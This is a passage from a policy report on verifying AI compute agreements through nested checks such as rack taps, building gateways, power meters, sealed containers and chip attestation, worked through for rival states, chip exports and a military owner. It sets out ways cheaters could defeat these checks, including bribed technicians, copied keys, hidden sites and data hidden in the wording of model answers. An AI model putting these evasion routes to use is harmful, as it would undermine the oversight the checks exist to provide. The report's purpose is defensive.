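chance of escaping both = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 percent

But if one insider or supplier can defeat both checks, the chance that both fail could be as high as 10 percent, and the second boundary would then add no protection.

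Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that the cheater has a way to defeat both checks at once, such as a bribed technician who can reach both devices. Suppose the checks still miss 10 and 20 percent of transfers overall, and fail independently when there is no such technician. Then:

chance of escaping both = c + (0.10 − c) × (0.20 − c) ÷ (1 − c)

| Chance of a shared weakness (c) | Chance of escaping both checks |
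|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 10% |

A third check helps little if it shares the weakness of the first two. Suppose the site puts a seal on every chip, and the seals miss half of all breaches. If all three checks were independent, the seals would cut the chance of escape from 2 percent to 1 percent. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the same technician can defeat all three, the seals cut the chance of escape only from 5.8 to 5.4 percent. Vetting and supervising technicians until the chance that one could defeat every check fell to 1 percent would reduce escapes much more, even without the seals.

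Repeating the checks doesn't solve the problem either, because a technician who can defeat both devices once can probably do so again. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya also warns that a state could secretly rehearse an attack on a copy of the equipment and use it only after it worked reliably. He still considers this difficult, since the attack would have to get past every layer at once, on every attempt.

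The verifier also has to decide what to do when only one check raises an alarm. Responding in steps is better than acting only when both do. Waiting for both would reduce false alarms, but a cheat would escape whenever either check missed it, which would happen 28 percent of the time with the figures above (1 − 0.90 × 0.80). Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence could first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown. For example, the verifier could ask for an explanation after one alarm and investigate after two.

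### Cheating that avoids one of the boundaries

Multiplying the probabilities makes sense only if the cheater has to cross both boundaries. Two racks that secretly train a model together send nothing through the building's gateway, so the gateway can't detect them. A technician who removes a drive from a rack and carries it out of the building avoids both taps, so only the guards, cameras and seals can help.

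Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a sensible cheater will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. Suppose the verifier would catch 98 percent of cheating at declared sites but only half of all hidden sites. The cheater would build a hidden site. Adding another boundary at the declared sites could raise the detection rate there to 99 percent, but the cheater's chance of getting caught would still be 50 percent.

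A cheater could also combine several small violations. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a stricter limit for each part of the system to account for this. For example, a verifier that would worry about 800 secret H100s could aim to detect 400 misused chips at declared sites and 400 hidden ones.

### What makes boundaries fail together

Harack and colleagues distinguish parallel checks, which can each detect a violation on their own, from compound checks, in which one check protects another. A rack's tap and a building's power meter are largely parallel. A guard who stops people from tampering with the tap is part of a compound check, and if the guard fails, the tap may fail too. Nested taps therefore need physical protection. Harack and colleagues warn that nesting gives far weaker guarantees if an attacker can reach the hardware.

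| What the boundaries share | How they can fail together | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier | The same hidden flaw is in both devices | Use different manufacturers, designs and software |
| Staff | One guard or technician can reach both devices | Use separate crews, and teams whose members watch one another |
| A secret key | A thief can forge reports from both devices | Give each device its own key |
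| Physical protection | An intruder who gets past the guards can alter both taps | Add cameras, seals and random inspections |
| Audit computers | A rigged computer approves false records from both taps | Require several independent computers to agree |
| The kind of evidence | A message hidden in the wording of an answer passes both taps | Rerun the model exactly, or measure something else, such as power |

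In the last row, two taps from different manufacturers, with different keys and guards, still record the same words. If the operator has hidden data in those words, the second tap adds almost no protection. A verifier with money for one more device might therefore be better off buying a power meter than another tap.

Aarne and Petrie propose using casings and processors from two rival blocs to address the problem of shared suppliers. They argue that countries outside both blocs could also trust such a device, as long as the blocs didn't collude.

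Extra layers can also make a scheme less acceptable. Harack and colleagues note that several checks together may reveal more about the owner's activities than any one alone. The parties could limit this by having secured computers analyze the evidence, but many of the checks would then depend on those computers.

### Three ways to protect a whole data center

The chip's own security features can be part of a nested design. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending them to an entire data center. Processors, GPUs and network chips can already attest to their identity and software, but only separately. The proposed system would combine these reports and add records of who entered the building and tamper-evident cameras whose footage outsiders can view. The operator could then prove what was running and that nobody had tampered with the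 machines.

The physical part of the proposal matters because ordinary attestation doesn't show where a chip is, and because the chip's key is much harder to extract unnoticed in a guarded building.

Aarne also sees commercial reasons to build such a system. AI companies could continuously prove to regulators that they met security requirements, and could give customers more reason to trust them. A company could also prove a general fact about a model, such as that it reasons in human-readable text, without revealing the weights.

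Aarne says the proposal still needs research and precise standards, since a law or treaty can't require something nobody has defined. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025), a student project that Aarne supervised, examined 84 standards and related documents from 19 organizations. It found mature standards for ordinary processors but not for GPUs. None covers the protected connection between a processor and a GPU's memory, although Nvidia has its own version, and none covers rerunning random samples of AI work. Ruiloba Portilla suggests starting with the ordinary processors that assign work and keep logs while standards for GPUs mature.

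*A system overview*, by contrast, relies on guarded taps around chips that the verifier doesn't trust. The main tap is at the edge of the building, and taps further inside are an additional defense.

Baker and colleagues want each of their six layers to be able, eventually, to verify the whole agreement without the others.

| Design | What carries most of the weight | What the other parts do | What could undermine it |
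|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne's proposal | The chips, which sign reports about their software | Cameras and access controls protect the chips | Stolen keys, or a chipmaker that the verifier distrusts |
| Tap-based design | Taps around pods or the building | Guards and shielding keep data from bypassing the taps | A corrupt guard or an undiscovered way out |
| Six-layer design | No single boundary | Chip features, taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence all provide evidence | A weakness that several layers share |

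Aarne's proposal suits a regulator or an ally that trusts the chipmaker. For rival states, the tap-based design is the better starting point, because neither side has to trust the other's chips. The six-layer design should be the most robust if it can be made to work, but the proposal describes its layers as only "largely independent". For example, taps and power sensors may depend on the same secured computers to analyze their data.

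### Rivals that allow only approved models

Suppose two rival states agree that their declared sites may run approved models but may not train any. The verifier has to see requests and answers, rerun a sample of the requests, and confirm that the racks aren't training a model together.

The rack is a good inner boundary for this rule because most models fit entirely within one. The imaginary site would have 1,389 tapped racks with limits on their outside traffic, in a guarded building with its own gateway. A power meter would provide separate evidence of any large-scale training.

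The states would reject single-chip enclosures because they would have to either trust the chips' keys or wait for new casings. They would reject trays because a tray's boundary cuts through the fast links between chips. A boundary around the building alone would not be enough, since the operator could train a model on 1,000 chips inside without being seen. Containers would make repairs harder for no benefit, because the site's address is already known.

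According to Cankaya's *A system overview*, the two sides would have to continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the taps' cables, any suspicious radio or sound signals, and everyone who enters and which devices they touch. Random inspections would be enough for the optical splitters, sensors and seals. The audits would run on at least three sets of computers, one each for the prover, the verifier and a third party.

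The rule keeps the audits fairly simple, because a model is either on the approved list or not. Cankaya considers it much harder to detect someone using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, because that requires judging what the model's answers mean. The states could add a rule against forbidden uses later without replacing the taps, which already record the necessary evidence.

Some racks, such as those that run AI agents on the internet, might not fit the scheme at first. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires owners to switch chips off if the available methods can't provide enough assurance, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a shutdown reliable even in the worst case, because the operator can cut the power to a whole building at a single point. The shutdown requirement also gives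 owners a strong reason to help make the taps work.

The largest remaining gap is hidden hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if dangerous models come to need less computing, monitoring known sites will still be manageable when finding hidden ones has become intractable. At the declared site, a single rack could still train a smaller model, and approved models could write training data for forbidden ones.

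If many racks began to need exemptions from the traffic limit, that would suggest the rack was too small, probably because newer models no longer fit in one. The states could enlarge the unit, but each unit could then do more hidden training. If an unapproved model appeared that one of the states must have trained, either the racks could do too much training undetected or that state had hidden chips.

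### Chips exported to a third country

Suppose a supplier state has allowed a foreign company to buy 100,000 chips and wants to know that they stay in the company's data center. The best sizes for this are the chip, which can respond to timed messages, and the building, where inspectors can count the chips. The supplier can rely on the chips' keys more readily than a rival could, because a company under the supplier's laws designed the chips.

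Using both methods protects better against copied keys. Suppose the buyer has a 20 percent chance of secretly copying the keys of 1,000 chips, moving those chips elsewhere and having other computers answer for them. An inspector who looks for 100 randomly chosen chips has about a 37 percent chance of picking none of the missing ones. The chance that both checks miss the theft is therefore about 7 percent.

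That result assumes the inspector doesn't rely on the same keys. If the inspector only checked each chip's signature, a dummy device with a copied key could pass. The inspector should also examine the hardware, or make it run a calculation that only a real AI chip could finish in time.

The supplier would have little reason to tap the racks, since the rule doesn't cover what the chips compute, and tapping would require the buyer to store its customers' data for audits. Containers would add nothing at a known address. Casings that destroy the chips after tampering would be excessive and might drive the buyer to another supplier.

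If the supplier also cared how the buyer used the chips, Aarne's proposal would be a natural next step. Ruiloba Portilla notes that importers of US chips could use attestation to show they were using the chips for the stated purpose. Aarne adds that AI companies could deploy their models abroad more securely. The buyer would have a commercial reason to cooperate, unlike most rivals under a treaty.

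The main remaining gap is remote use. Someone in a banned country could rent the chips over the internet without moving them. Many proposals share this gap. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, only two would make computing providers check who their customers are, and only one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

If a banned developer trained a model on chips that had never left the approved building, the supplier would know it had chosen the wrong sizes. It would then need identity checks on the buyer's customers, or evidence from the racks about what they were running, because more location checks would not help.

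### A military owner that hides its locations

In the third case, an army agrees to use its hidden computers only for inference and to develop models only at known sites. It could keep the hidden computers in sealed containers and develop the models in guarded data centers with tapped racks.

The army would reject timed signals to individual chips in the hidden computers, because the replies could reveal where the chips were. It would also reject inspections of the buildings that house the computers. Each rack inside a container could still have its own tap and key, but the army would probably release only traffic totals.

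Because nobody from the other side guards the site, the container's shell and sensors have to carry most of the weight. Random recalls provide a second check, but a weak one if the cheater opens only a few containers. Suppose the army spreads 100,000 chips over 348 containers and tampers with four, which hold 1,152 chips. If the verifier recalls 30 at random, it has only a 30 percent chance of including one of the four. If there is a 20 percent chance that the sensors in all four miss the intrusion, the chance that both checks fail is:

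0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, or 14 percent

If the verifier recalled a different 30 containers each year, it would have examined 120 after four years, and the chance that both checks had failed would be less than 4 percent. This assumes that inspectors always recognize tampering and that the army can't repair the damage before a recall. Four years is also a long time to wait for evidence of a secret military project.

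Until such containers exist, the states may need a simpler arrangement. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could begin by exempting a limited number of sites or tasks. For example, an exemption for 800 H100s would allow about 10^25 unchecked operations a year. The verifier would need factory and sales records to check that the army had no more than 800 of the chips.

The army could also give the verifier a cryptographic commitment to a list of its hidden sites. It would reveal individual entries after a delay that became shorter over the years. Harack and colleagues warn that the list could be false and that a long delay might conceal the lie. The verifier should therefore be able to choose at random which entries the army must reveal.

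Even a working container would leave serious gaps, since the army could still train a model inside it or use permitted models to help develop new ones. If the army kept postponing recalls or its containers often lost contact, even for honest reasons, a small, fixed exemption would be better than containers, which would leave a large hidden force that the verifier only appeared to be monitoring.

### Which boundaries to introduce first

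The order should depend mainly on what is ready:

1. **Site perimeters.** Owners declare their data centers, inspectors count the chips, and guards and cameras watch the doors. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews can start at the same time because they need no new technology. If the agreement can't tolerate unverified work, the chips stay off.
2. **Gateways and trial taps.** Engineers install power meters and gateways at the edge of each building. They also tap a few racks and invite experts to try to defeat the equipment.
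3. **Taps on every rack.** Audit computers begin routine checks, and owners can switch racks back on as the taps arrive.
4. **New chips.** Chips with better security features become an additional boundary as owners replace old hardware.

Governments can also make each step gradual. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors from a neutral party could go in first and the rival's own inspectors could take over later. They estimate that focused work could produce devices outside the chip in as little as several months.

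Waiting for new chips would leave a lot of computing unchecked. During the 3.7 to 7.9 years that Petrie and Aarne expect the changeover to take, the imaginary site alone could complete between 46 and almost 100 training runs of 10^26 operations. Any old chips still in use afterward would need taps and guards anyway.

Early taps also preserve evidence, because no later chip can recover traffic that nobody recorded. Cankaya points out in *A system overview* that auditors can examine old records again with better software, so a cheater has to anticipate methods that don't exist yet. A tap installed in 2027 could help auditors in 2030 expose an earlier violation, if the owner has to keep the records that long.

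Early equipment will have weaknesses that a rival could learn to exploit, which is the best argument for waiting. But the first generation of new chips will have weaknesses too, and a faulty tap is much easier to replace than a faulty chip. Harack and colleagues note that important parts of nuclear arms control also needed several rounds of improvement before they worked.

Chipmakers should still start work now, because the new chips will take years to develop. Rival states should keep the taps and guards after the chips arrive. Otherwise, the whole scheme could again depend on one manufacturer's keys.
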